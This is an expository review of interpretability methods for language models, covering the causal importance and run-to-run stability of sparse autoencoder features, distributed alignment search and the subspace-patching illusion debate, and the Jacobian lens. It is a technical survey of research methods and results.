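Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, tested whether larger dictionaries contain more features that affect the output. They compared seven SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with widths from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features and about the same average number of features active at a time. They counted a feature as firing if it was active more than once in 10,000 tokens. Each feature's causal score was the average absolute value of its activation times the gradient of a measure of output change, over 200 text prompts. They set the cut-off for this score at the level that the top 2% of features reached in the smallest dictionary, and used the same cut-off for the others.

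As the dictionary grew 64-fold, the number of firing features grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, and the number of causally active features grew 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427.

The growth in the number of causally active features depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off ten times lower, the number grew 21-fold, faster than the number of firing features. It grew 12-fold at 0.3 times the original cut-off, 3.1-fold at three times and 4.4-fold at ten times. The result failed the robustness criterion that Sarkar and Deka had set in advance. A second sweep in their appendix, from a quarter of the cut-off to four times it, found growth of 4.0 to 4.7 times, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold growth in the first sweep. The number of causally active features also depended on matching the SAEs for sparsity, and reached 28,801 in another set of SAEs without this matching.

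A feature can also matter and still fall below the cut-off for two reasons. The score is an average over ordinary text, so a rarely active feature scores low even if it has a large effect whenever it fires, and wide dictionaries contain many rarely active features. A wider dictionary may also split one influential feature into several weaker ones. Sarkar and Deka suspect that this is why the number of causally active features first fell, from 328 to 171 at a width of 65,536, before it rose. The sweep is therefore better evidence that most added features have little average effect on general text than that the model does not use them.

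Which features have the highest causal scores depends heavily on the text used. On sentences that tested subject-verb agreement, the top 5% of features by causal score in one layer of Pythia-70M included 55 of the 56 that Marks and colleagues had identified there in their subject-verb circuits. On general text, the same method recovered only 4% of them.

Munigety compared how selectively ten features in GPT-2 small fired with how much ablating each one affected the output. Each feature responded to one name when that name was the correct completion. Munigety defined selectivity as a feature's average activation when its name was the right answer, divided by its average activation when the same name was the wrong one. The correlation between selectivity and the effect of ablation was −0.56. The features for Sid and Eve had the highest selectivity, 321 and 165, but the two smallest effects,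 0.34 and 0.30 logits. The feature for Jane had a selectivity of 19 and the largest effect, 1.16 logits.

With only ten features, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, and the SAE was small and trained on 2,000 prompts. The correlation therefore does not establish that selective features generally matter less, though nothing suggested that they matter more. As monitors, all ten features perfectly separated prompts where their name was the answer from prompts without it (AUROC 1.00), even after the rewording that halved the average effect of ablating them. On names absent from the SAE's training data, three other features were dominant, so a list of "name features" made from the original prompts would have missed them.

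Mueller and colleagues tested whether a feature that responds to one concept also controls only that concept. They used generated sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Most SAE features responded to only one of these concepts, but each concept was spread over many features, and sparse probes kept improving until they used at least ten features. For steering, the researchers chose the feature with the highest gradient-based effect on each concept, because earlier work had found that the features that detect a concept in the input often differ from those that control it in the output.

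Steering changed the intended concept but also many others. Mueller and colleagues define selectivity differently from Munigety, as the size of the effect on the intended concept divided by the summed sizes of the effects on unrelated ones. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.32 for ReLU and TopK SAEs. At 0.25, the unwanted effects add up to four times the wanted one, although they are spread over several concepts. Increasing the correlation between two concepts in the SAE's training data from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference, so correlated training data cannot be the main cause. The steering strength may be part of the cause, since Mueller and colleagues set each feature to five times its maximum.

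Each feature that Mueller and colleagues steered affected several concepts, but these side effects were predictable. When they steered two features at once, the change in a concept's log-odds was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each one alone, so the features did not interfere with each other.

### Injecting tokens to test "reasoning" features

Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing activations on written reasoning with activations on other text. Ma and colleagues tested features chosen this way in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each combination, they took the 100 features that differed most between the two kinds of text and found the words that activated each feature most strongly. They then inserted a few of those words into ordinary text. If a feature tracks reasoning, these insertions should hardly activate it.

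Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, counting any increase of at least 0.2 standard deviations. In the main experiments, between 23% and 66% rose by 0.8 standard deviations or more.

Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that did not respond. They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to propose what each feature might detect, then to write ordinary text that should activate the feature and reworded reasoning that should not. After up to ten rounds, none of the 248 met the criteria for a reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The standard is strict because a feature had to survive a deliberate search for counterexamples. It also applies only to single features, so reasoning could still be spread over many.

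Token injection tests what makes a feature fire but doesn't show how the feature affects the output, so a feature that responds to "wait" could still influence the model's reasoning. Ma and colleagues steered three features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct by adding twice their maximum activation. Accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another, although they describe the changes across their benchmarks as minimal. Both GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that steering disrupted the model's answers more generally.

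### Putting causal effect into training

Instead of searching a finished dictionary for causal features, researchers can change what the SAE learns. After finding features that did nothing when clamped, Menon and colleagues added a third term to the loss:

L = L_reconstruction + α·L_sparsity + β·L_causal.

The new term compares two tokens in the same sequence whose feature activations, f₁ and f₂, are close together. Let g be everything that turns feature activations into output logits: the decoder and the rest of the model. For a random t between 0 and 1,

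L_causal = ‖g(t·f₁ + (1 − t)·f₂) − [t·g(f₁) + (1 − t)·g(f₂)]‖², up to a constant factor.

Moving the features a fraction of the way from one token to the other should move the output the same fraction of the way. With this term, clamping the adjective feature in the English fragment shifted the mix of parts of speech in the generated text in the predicted direction. It also made the text much less grammatical once the shift became noticeable.

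The term is zero whenever g is linear, so it favours features whose influence on the output is close to linear. A feature with no influence also makes it zero, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments rather than the formula. Menon and colleagues found causal features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, which in this grammar determine what can come next wherever they appear. They found none for nouns. The word after a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object, and working that out requires attention, which is strongly nonlinear. The method also found no causal features in the bracket and arithmetic languages, which rely heavily on attention too.

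End-to-end training is more direct because it inserts the reconstruction into the model and penalises any change in the model's predictions. In the toy model, this would remove the reward for rebuilding x₂. But the penalty applies to all the features together, so finding what any one of them does would take a separate intervention.

### Whether the same features come back

Two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different features, though they should find the same ones if those features belong to the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) changed only the random starting weights of an SAE with about 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, and found that just 30% of the features were shared between runs.

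Features that recur across runs tend to be more useful. Barez and colleagues note that frequent features with a clear meaning are usually stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared many models and SAE designs and found that stable features carried most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the unstable features cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across runs. Two runs can therefore find the same subspace but divide it into different directions.

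Delisle and Tan found an exception among the most important features, which were less likely than random features to have a match in another run. They measured each feature's importance by how much ablating it raised the model's prediction loss, and counted it as matched if another run had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. In five models, on average 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

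The cause is again the single direction that holds most of the variance. Call it (1, 0), and suppose the SAE must reconstruct the activation (6, 0). It can use one feature along (1, 0) with activation 6, or two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with activation 5 each, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK training does not favor either solution, and different runs find different ones. Ablating one of the pair leaves (3, 4) or (3, −4). The model then receives a large value in a coordinate that should be zero, so the feature looks very important. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction, they reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage.

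An L1 penalty favours the single feature because its total activation is 6 rather than 10. In GPT-2, adding an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE raised the share of recurring features among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. The two Gemma-2 models did not have the problem, as their shares were already 87% and 92%. In their circuits, Marks and colleagues also rank features by their effect, but they used L1 SAEs, which did not show the problem in any of the eight models where Delisle and Tan compared designs.

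Some instability between runs may reflect too little training. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that had learned modular arithmetic. The reconstruction error levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between runs kept improving for more than 1,000 passes. When the error levelled off, directions from different runs still matched no better than random ones.

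Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make a stronger case for stability. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M, that the directions do not overlap too much, and that the inputs include a wide enough variety of combinations. From this they prove that no other list can describe every activation exactly using fewer than K directions for each, and that any shorter list must sometimes use at least 2K. They also prove that, under further conditions, a dictionary too small to hold the whole list still approximately recovers the most common directions, provided it allows a suitable number of active features. Features in a small SAE should therefore reappear in larger ones.

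Tests reported in October 2026 used two models that turn texts into vectors, and SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had matches in every larger SAE. Between pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of text, 26% to 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. The tests also covered feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small SAE is replaced by several narrow ones in a larger SAE. In some cases the broad feature disappeared at middle sizes and returned at the largest, alongside the narrow ones.

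These results are compatible with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary, so a small set of features can be stable while many others change from run to run. Peng and colleagues also studied vectors that summarise whole texts, whereas a residual stream feeds the later layers of a model that is generating text. Their theory concerns which features are common in the data. A common feature that later layers ignore, like x₂ in the toy model, could recur in every run.

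## Subspaces trained by swapping activations

Researchers can start with a hypothesis about a language model's computation, then train a subspace so that swapping the activations in it between two inputs changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. SAEs, by contrast, are trained without regard to how the model uses its activations.

### Causal abstraction

A causal model consists of variables and rules for computing some of them from others. For prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The currency of Japan is", a simple one has a variable C for the country, a variable Q for what the prompt asks about, and one rule:

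answer = lookup(Q, C).

A neural network is a causal model with a variable for every number it computes. The theory of causal abstraction defines when a small, high-level model is a faithful simplification of a large one. The definition depends on an alignment, which pairs each high-level variable with a part of the network's activations and translates that part's values into values of the variable.

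An interchange intervention tests whether the network follows this rule by checking whether the two models still agree after the swap. Correct answers alone can't show this, because a table with a stored answer for every prompt would also produce them. If the base is "The capital of France is" and the source is "The currency of Japan is", giving C its source value in the high-level model produces "Tokyo", which is the right answer to neither prompt. If swapping the aligned part of the network's activation also produces "Tokyo", that part carries the country separately from the question. Swapping the whole activation would instead produce "yen", the answer to the source prompt.

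According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), perfect interchange intervention accuracy for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. Language models rarely reach perfect accuracy, so researchers test a sample of swaps and treat accuracy as a matter of degree.

### Distributed alignment search

Early versions of the test aligned each variable with its own group of neurons. A small example shows what they could miss. Let c be −1 for France and 1 for Japan, let q be −1 for capital and 1 for currency, and suppose two neurons store both:

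h = c·(0.8, 0.6) + q·(−0.6, 0.8).

Replacing either neuron alone does not give "Tokyo". Later layers compute the answer from the signs of c and q. The base activation is (−0.2, −1.4) and the source activation is (0.2, 1.4). Replacing only the first neuron gives (0.2, −1.4), where c = −0.68 and q = −1.24, so the answer is still "Paris". Replacing only the second gives c = 0.68 and q = 1.24, so the answer is "yen".

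We can instead swap along v = (0.8, 0.6). The value of v·h is −1 on the base and 1 on the source, so the intervention adds 2v to the base activation and gives (1.4, −0.2). This result has c = 1 and q = −1, and the answer is "Tokyo".

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, finds such directions by gradient descent:

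1. The researcher writes down a high-level model and chooses a variable, a place in the network and a number of dimensions, k.
2. The researcher draws pairs of base and source inputs and uses the high-level model to compute the answer that each swap should produce.
3. The network runs on both inputs. An orthogonal matrix R rotates the two activations, the source's first k coordinates replace the base's, and Rᵀ rotates the result back:

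   h ← Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ R h(b) + m ∘ R h(s)],

   where m has k ones followed by zeros and ∘ multiplies entry by entry.
4. The remaining layers run, and a cross-entropy loss compares the output with the predicted answer. Gradient descent adjusts R and leaves the network's weights alone.
5. After training, the researcher measures the interchange intervention accuracy.

When there are several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the subspace formed by the remaining coordinates as causally irrelevant. Different choices of subspace for a variable can be equally accurate. In the example with two neurons, every direction within 22.5° of (0.8, 0.6) gives the right answer for all pairs.

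Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that takes four objects and determines whether (w = x) = (y = z). Their high-level model computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached 100% accuracy with this high-level model, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. In the third layer, DAS reached 50%, which is chance, presumably because the network had already combined the two equalities.

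They then tested whether the subspace for w = x held the relation or just the two objects by training a second rotation inside it to isolate the identity of w. The second rotation reached 51%, so the network had kept only the relation.

The same check changed the interpretation of a second experiment. In it, a version of BERT fine-tuned by Geiger and colleagues judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, with "car" in place of "taxi", for example. DAS found a subspace for whether the first word entails the second, again with 100% accuracy. But this subspace split into two parts that held the identities of the two words, with accuracies of 97% to 98%. So the perfect score did not show that the model represented the relation at that point.

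Geiger and colleagues measured these accuracies on the same pairs they used for training, and a flexible search can find effects that the network never learned. They tested for this by running DAS on untrained networks with random weights. DAS could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. They conclude that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviours out of random structure. However, the result for wide networks suggests that DAS might find unlearned effects in language models, which also have wide layers.

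### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS needs a value for k, and trying every value is expensive. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced the ones and zeros in m with a learned boundary b. For a single variable that starts at the first coordinate, and leaving out a similar factor for the lower edge, coordinate i has the weight

mᵢ = σ((b − i)/β).

With b = 3 and β = 1, the second coordinate has a weight of 0.73 and the fourth 0.27, so both contribute to the swap and the gradient can move b. Training gradually lowers β. At β = 0.1, the weights are almost exactly 1 and 0, and the researchers round them for evaluation.

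Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 dimensions at each position. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to say whether the amount was in the range, which it did correctly 85% of the time. They wrote four high-level models that all solve the task perfectly, so behaviour alone could not distinguish between them. One checks the amount against the lower bound, and another checks it against each bound separately. Both had interchange accuracy at least as high as Alpaca's accuracy on the task. The other two, one based on the midpoint of the range and one that passes on the range as a single variable, peaked at about 72%. Random rotations score about 60% on these two and 50% on the boundary checks, so the gap between the two pairs is wider when measured from these baselines than in the raw scores.

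Differential binary masking keeps the original neurons and learns only which ones to swap. This is equivalent to fixing R as the identity matrix and training m. The selected neurons are easy to list, but the method would fail on the two-neuron example because each neuron carries both variables.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others

Swapping a subspace to change a city's country may also change the city's other attributes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset for measuring this, covering five types of entity. Cities, for example, have a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. To test a subspace for continent, the researcher takes the subspace's value from a sentence about Tokyo and inserts it into two prompts about Paris, one on its continent and one on its language. The model should now complete the first with "Asia" but still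 complete the second with "French".

Cause is the proportion of prompts about the target attribute where the answer changes to the source entity's value. Iso is the proportion of prompts about other attributes where the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is

Disentangle = ½(Cause + Iso).

When the two cities differ in every attribute, swapping everything about the city scores 1 for Cause and 0 for Iso, while swapping nothing scores 0 for Cause and 1 for Iso. Both get 0.5 overall, which is the baseline. A score of 1 may be impossible because a country determines its continent, and the model may not store the two separately.

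Ordinary DAS is trained only for the intended change. Huang and colleagues added the second requirement to the training objective to make multi-task DAS (MDAS). MDAS did best among the methods they compared on Llama 2 7B, though it had the advantage of being trained on the same two quantities that the benchmark measures. To limit overfitting, they tested each method on entities or prompt templates held out of training.

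### Tracing a rule of English grammar

*Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) uses DAS to study a puzzle in syntax. English speakers accept "I know what she looked down and saw", where "what" is the object of "saw", but tend to reject "I know what she hates art and loves", which has the same structure. Linguists use the term "islands" for phrases that block the link between a word like "what" and its verb. Human ratings vary from sentence to sentence, and the preferences of 25 language models correlated with them at between 0.54 and 0.80.

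Boguraev and Mahowald trained one-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2-0.5B on simpler sentence pairs, such as "I saw what she got", which can end there, and "I saw that she got", which needs an object. They then swapped activations in these subspaces on sentences with two joined verbs. The swaps worked better on sentences where the model more readily linked "what" to the verb. This suggests that the models use one mechanism for all these sentences and block it to varying degrees.

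To find what blocks the link, they trained new directions to make unacceptable sentences behave like acceptable ones. They used six phrases of each kind and kept two of each for testing. When they projected all 33 phrases in the study onto these directions, the positions correlated strongly with how far each model allowed the link. DAS was not trained on the intermediate cases, so this correlation is better evidence than success on the training pairs. As a further control, they trained directions on the same pairs with the labels flipped and subtracted their effect.

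The direction's meaning is less certain. Boguraev and Mahowald projected 100,000 snippets from old books onto one of the GPT-2 directions, at the word "and". Snippets such as "crept up and stolen" fell near the acceptable end and "meat and bread" near the other. This correlation suggested, but did not establish, that the model distinguishes an "and" that links events from one that lists things. A simple classifier could also separate the 16 training and test phrases perfectly using only word vectors for the first verb phrase, and Boguraev and Mahowald say they cannot rule out surface properties such as whether the verb takes an object.

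### The subspace-patching illusion

A swap can have exactly the predicted effect even though the model does not use the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when a direction combines two parts:

- A causally disconnected part, n, differs between the two inputs, but no later computation reads it.
- A dormant part, d, has nearly the same value on all ordinary inputs, but would change the output if something moved it.

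Swapping n alone has no effect because nothing reads it. Swapping d alone has no effect because the source and base values are the same. Now let n and d be at right angles with length 1, and swap along

v = (n + d)/√2.

Since d·h is the same on both inputs, the difference in v·h comes entirely from n:

v·h(s) − v·h(b) = [n·h(s) − n·h(b)]/√2.

The intervention adds this multiple of v, which moves the activation along d as well as n. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, the n part vanishes because Wn = 0, and the result changes by

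½[n·h(s) − n·h(b)] · Wd.

So n supplies the correlation with the concept, d supplies the effect on the output, and the swap joins them.

Makelov and colleagues give a three-neuron example. The network turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third neuron carries the signal, the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third neuron gives the same answer, so you can't tell from the output which direction the network normally uses.

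This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons, and a matrix W_out maps their activations to an update with 768 entries. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space therefore have no effect on the update. Activations along some of these dimensions will still vary with the concept, because the MLP receives the whole residual stream as input.

Makelov and colleagues showed the illusion on the task that Munigety studied, where GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that the model does this with attention heads that pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained one-dimensional subspaces for this position signal in the hidden neurons of that MLP and in the residual stream just after it. They also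 swapped only the connected part of each subspace. For the MLP, they removed the component that W_out maps to zero. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later layer, so there they kept only the component that three important attention heads read.

| What they swapped | Fall in the right name's lead (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP direction, connected part only | 13.5 | 0.2 |
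| Whole MLP activation | −8.0 | 0.0 |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual-stream direction, connected part only | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

The lead is again measured in logits, and a fall of more than 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average. Swapping activations along the MLP direction nearly halves the lead, but swapping the whole MLP activation slightly increases it. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect in both checks. Its cosine similarity is 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of the name-copying heads.

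Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so such a direction is weak evidence about what the MLP had learned. The illusion also appeared with 100-dimensional subspaces, which makes it unlikely that one dimension was too few to capture a real signal.

In a larger model, GPT-2 XL, they found MLP directions that changed the facts the model stated, for example placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Again, the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part. They connect this to ROME, which edits a fact by making a small change to W_out. In layers 20 to 35, a subspace intervention with a large disconnected part closely reproduced ROME's edits. This would explain why such edits can succeed in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

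### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept most of the measurements but reject the word "illusion". When they ran DAS on the same task, it reached an interchange accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. The right name's lead can fall by 50% without changing behaviour, as when its probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so three components with this effect would together change it.

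Another objection is that the check can reject a good direction. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron carries the signal, but its direction (0, 0, 1) includes a component that doesn't affect the output. Removing that component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that a swap from 1 to 5 along this vector gives an output of only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

That figure holds only if the shortened vector keeps its length of 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, the swap produces the full 5. But the connected part of the illusory direction then also produces 5, because the network has a single output and both vectors point along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice the share kept by the direction the network uses. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the check fails in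 this network, though it can distinguish more directions in an MLP whose update has 768 entries.

They also argue that it is arbitrary to call one direction real and the other illusory. Makelov and colleagues agree for the three-neuron network, where rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions trade roles. But they reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream, and the two have different functions. They also concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out, but think this is unlikely to happen in layer after layer.

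The reply's criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts, so the direction only had to make the model give the source's answer for that pair and might not work for others. The name experiment doesn't have this problem, because they tested that direction on new names and sentence templates.

The practical advice largely holds despite the dispute. Swapping the whole MLP shows that it doesn't carry the position signal in normal operation, though anyone who relied on the 46.7% would conclude that it does. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream, which every update at a token position passes through, and checking the result with something other than the output DAS was trained to produce.

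### Using behaviour instead of concept labels

DAS can only test a high-level model that someone has already written. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, needs only a division of the language model's responses into classes, which can come from clustering its output probabilities.

The running example is a model that reads short biographies and predicts whether the person earns six figures. Suppose it usually outputs yes for high-income occupations and no for low-income ones. For medium-income occupations, it outputs yes more often for men than for women. This gives four classes of behaviour and two underlying, unlabelled concepts, occupation and gender.

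The method assumes that each concept is the only one that has to change to get from some class to another. Gender alone separates medium-income men from medium-income women, and occupation alone separates high earners from low earners. A second assumption is that the log-odds between classes are linear in the concepts. An encoder τ maps the language model's activation g(x) to a few coordinates, and training has two goals:

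- A simple classifier must be able to predict the class from τ(g(x)).
- For each pair of classes k and l, there must be examples for which τ(g(x_l)) − τ(g(x_k)) is close to a vector δ_kl with only one nonzero entry.

In practice, the training procedure samples several examples from both classes and applies the second condition only to the closest match. Requiring every pair to satisfy this condition would be too strict, because most pairs of people differ in many ways. The δ vectors must together cover every coordinate.

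The classifier alone could recover the concepts only up to a linear transformation and a shift, so each coordinate might mix gender and occupation. The one-entry condition rules out this mixing, because changing gender alone would then change both coordinates. Goyal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method recovers the concepts up to their order and scale.

On artificial data with two linearly mixed concepts, the recovered coordinates had an average correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.76 for an autoencoder and 0.60 for an autoencoder that also predicted the class. With three concepts and a complicated nonlinear mixture, the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the better of the two autoencoders.

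The training never intervenes on the language model. The word "causal" in the method's name is justified by the assumptions, which may fail if a change in behaviour always requires two concepts to change together. A researcher would still have to swap the learned coordinates inside the model to test whether the model uses them.

### Dividing the whole space without labels

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) finds subspaces without using concept labels or classes of behaviour. It starts from the observation that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "cat". Such features can overlap in a small subspace without interfering because only one is active at a time, while features that often occur together need separate directions. In a toy model with 40 features,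 split into two groups of mutually exclusive features, training put the groups in orthogonal subspaces.

To find such subspaces, Huang and Hahn train an orthogonal matrix that rotates the activations, and divide the rotated coordinates into blocks. The objective is to minimise the average distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour within each block:

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ dist(ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾, nearest other ĥ⁽ˢ⁾),

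where ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of activation n in block s. Suppose three exclusive features lie in the x–y plane and two others lie along z. Projected onto the x–y plane, all activations fall on three lines, so each has close neighbours. Projected onto the x–z plane, they spread out. Training starts with small blocks and merges two of them whenever their mutual information, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, remains high.

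They tested the blocks in GPT-2 small with five pieces of information that earlier work had located, such as the identity of the previous token. They swapped one block at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the effect was distributed across blocks. The coefficient is 0 if all blocks have an equal effect and close to 1 if a single block has nearly all of it. Averaged over the tests, with and without adjustments for the size and variance of the blocks, it was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the next-best method and 0.21 for a random rotation. Without the adjustments, the next-best method did better on two of the five tests.

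A high score shows that the effect is concentrated, but not that the block contains only the intended information. The main advantage is that the division into blocks is the same for every input, whereas an SAE's active features vary between inputs. Researchers could therefore use the model's weights to trace which blocks an attention head reads from and writes to.

### Sparse sets of neurons across layers

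All these methods look for directions within one layer. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) instead selects a small number of individual neurons from the outputs of attention heads throughout the network. The aim is to make a model perform a task, such as translating a word, without instructions or examples in the prompt.

For each neuron, they calculate a′, its average activation on prompts with ten worked examples minus its average on prompts with none. They multiply a′ by a smoothed gradient of the correct answer's logit, much as Marks and colleagues do for SAE features, and keep the n neurons with the largest products. The intervention then adds a multiple of the difference to each:

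a ← a + s·a′.

The first estimate treats each neuron separately, but the neurons' effects interact. On English-to-French translation, some of the 16 neurons with the highest estimated benefit lowered the correct answer's logit. Ernst and colleagues therefore adjust the multipliers and the choice of neurons together for up to 50 steps, using at most n neurons. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks where the answer appears in the prompt and six where it does not.

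| Intervention | In prompt: Llama 3.2 (%) | Qwen 3 (%) | Gemma 3 (%) | Not in prompt: Llama 3.2 (%) | Qwen 3 (%) | Gemma 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Function vector, best layer | 63 | 43 | – | 57 | 33 | – |
| 64 neurons, first estimate | 73 | 65 | 74 | 66 | 53 | 72 |
| 64 neurons, after refinement | 98 | 98 | 96 | 89 | 87 | 86 |

A function vector is an average of attention-head outputs that researchers add to the residual stream. Unlike the refinement, it is not optimised for correct answers on training prompts, so some of the improvement comes from training rather than from choosing individual neurons. Spreading the neurons over several layers matters most for small sets, and a single layer is enough for sets of 64 or more.

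The method adds values instead of swapping them, so its success shows that these neurons can start the task, but not that the model normally uses them for it. The neurons are also not specific to one purpose. Ernst and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B towards 150 different concepts in open-ended writing, using a set of 256 neurons for each. The same 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so they made up at least a quarter of each set on average.

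## The Jacobian lens: directions defined by their average effect on the output

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at every layer. It needs no labels and no hypothesis about the model's computation, whereas distributed alignment search needs such a hypothesis and finds subspaces only for the variables in it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the J-lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compute the directions from derivatives, which measure how a small change to an activation would change the output.

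The J-lens builds on an older method, the logit lens, which treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. This gives every token a score, and the top few tokens serve as a description of the activation. The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers store concepts along the same directions as the last layer. This is reasonable in late layers, but in earlier ones the top tokens are often meaningless fragments. Before multiplying by W_U, the J-lens translates the activation into the last layer's coordinates, using a matrix estimated separately for each layer.

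### From derivatives to token directions

Let hₗ(t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and let z(t′) be the final-layer vector at position t′. Attention only looks backwards, so hₗ(t) can affect z at position t and at later positions. Adding a small vector δ to hₗ(t) changes z(t′) by approximately

K(t, t′)δ, where K(t, t′) = ∂z(t′)/∂hₗ(t).

K(t, t′) is a Jacobian, a d × d matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final vector changes with entry j of the activation.

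Each layer adds its update to the residual stream, so the Jacobian at the same position is the identity matrix plus the derivative of all the later updates. The logit lens keeps only the identity matrix. The Jacobian at a later position has no identity term, because a change can reach that position only through attention.

The J-lens matrix for a layer is the average of these Jacobians over prompts, source positions t and target positions t′ ≥ t:

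Jₗ = E[K(t, t′)].

To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗh)).

Row q of W_U Jₗ is the J-lens vector for token q. If w_q is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, its J-lens vector is

v_q = Jₗᵀw_q,

and its score before normalisation is v_q·h. The vector can therefore act as a probe for a single token, or as a direction for steering and ablation.

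The readout applies Jₗ to the whole activation, although a derivative describes only small changes, and it omits the constant term that a linear approximation would include. Its scores therefore predict the next token poorly. They rank the words that the activation tends to make more likely, now or later in the text.

The article *J-Space* (2026) applies the logit lens and the J-lens to Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layers 22 to 24, before body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replace it.

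### What averaging keeps and what it cancels

The Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with effects specific to that prompt. Suppose an activation has a direction for France, and we measure its effect in ten kinds of context. In all ten, moving along the direction by 1 raises the logit of "France" by 0.5. In each context it also raises the logit of a different word by 2, such as "Paris" in questions about capitals and "euro" in questions about currencies. A derivative taken only on a question about capitals would rank "Paris" first. Averaged over all ten contexts, the effect on "Paris" is 0.2 and the effect on "France" is still 0.5, so "France" ranks first.

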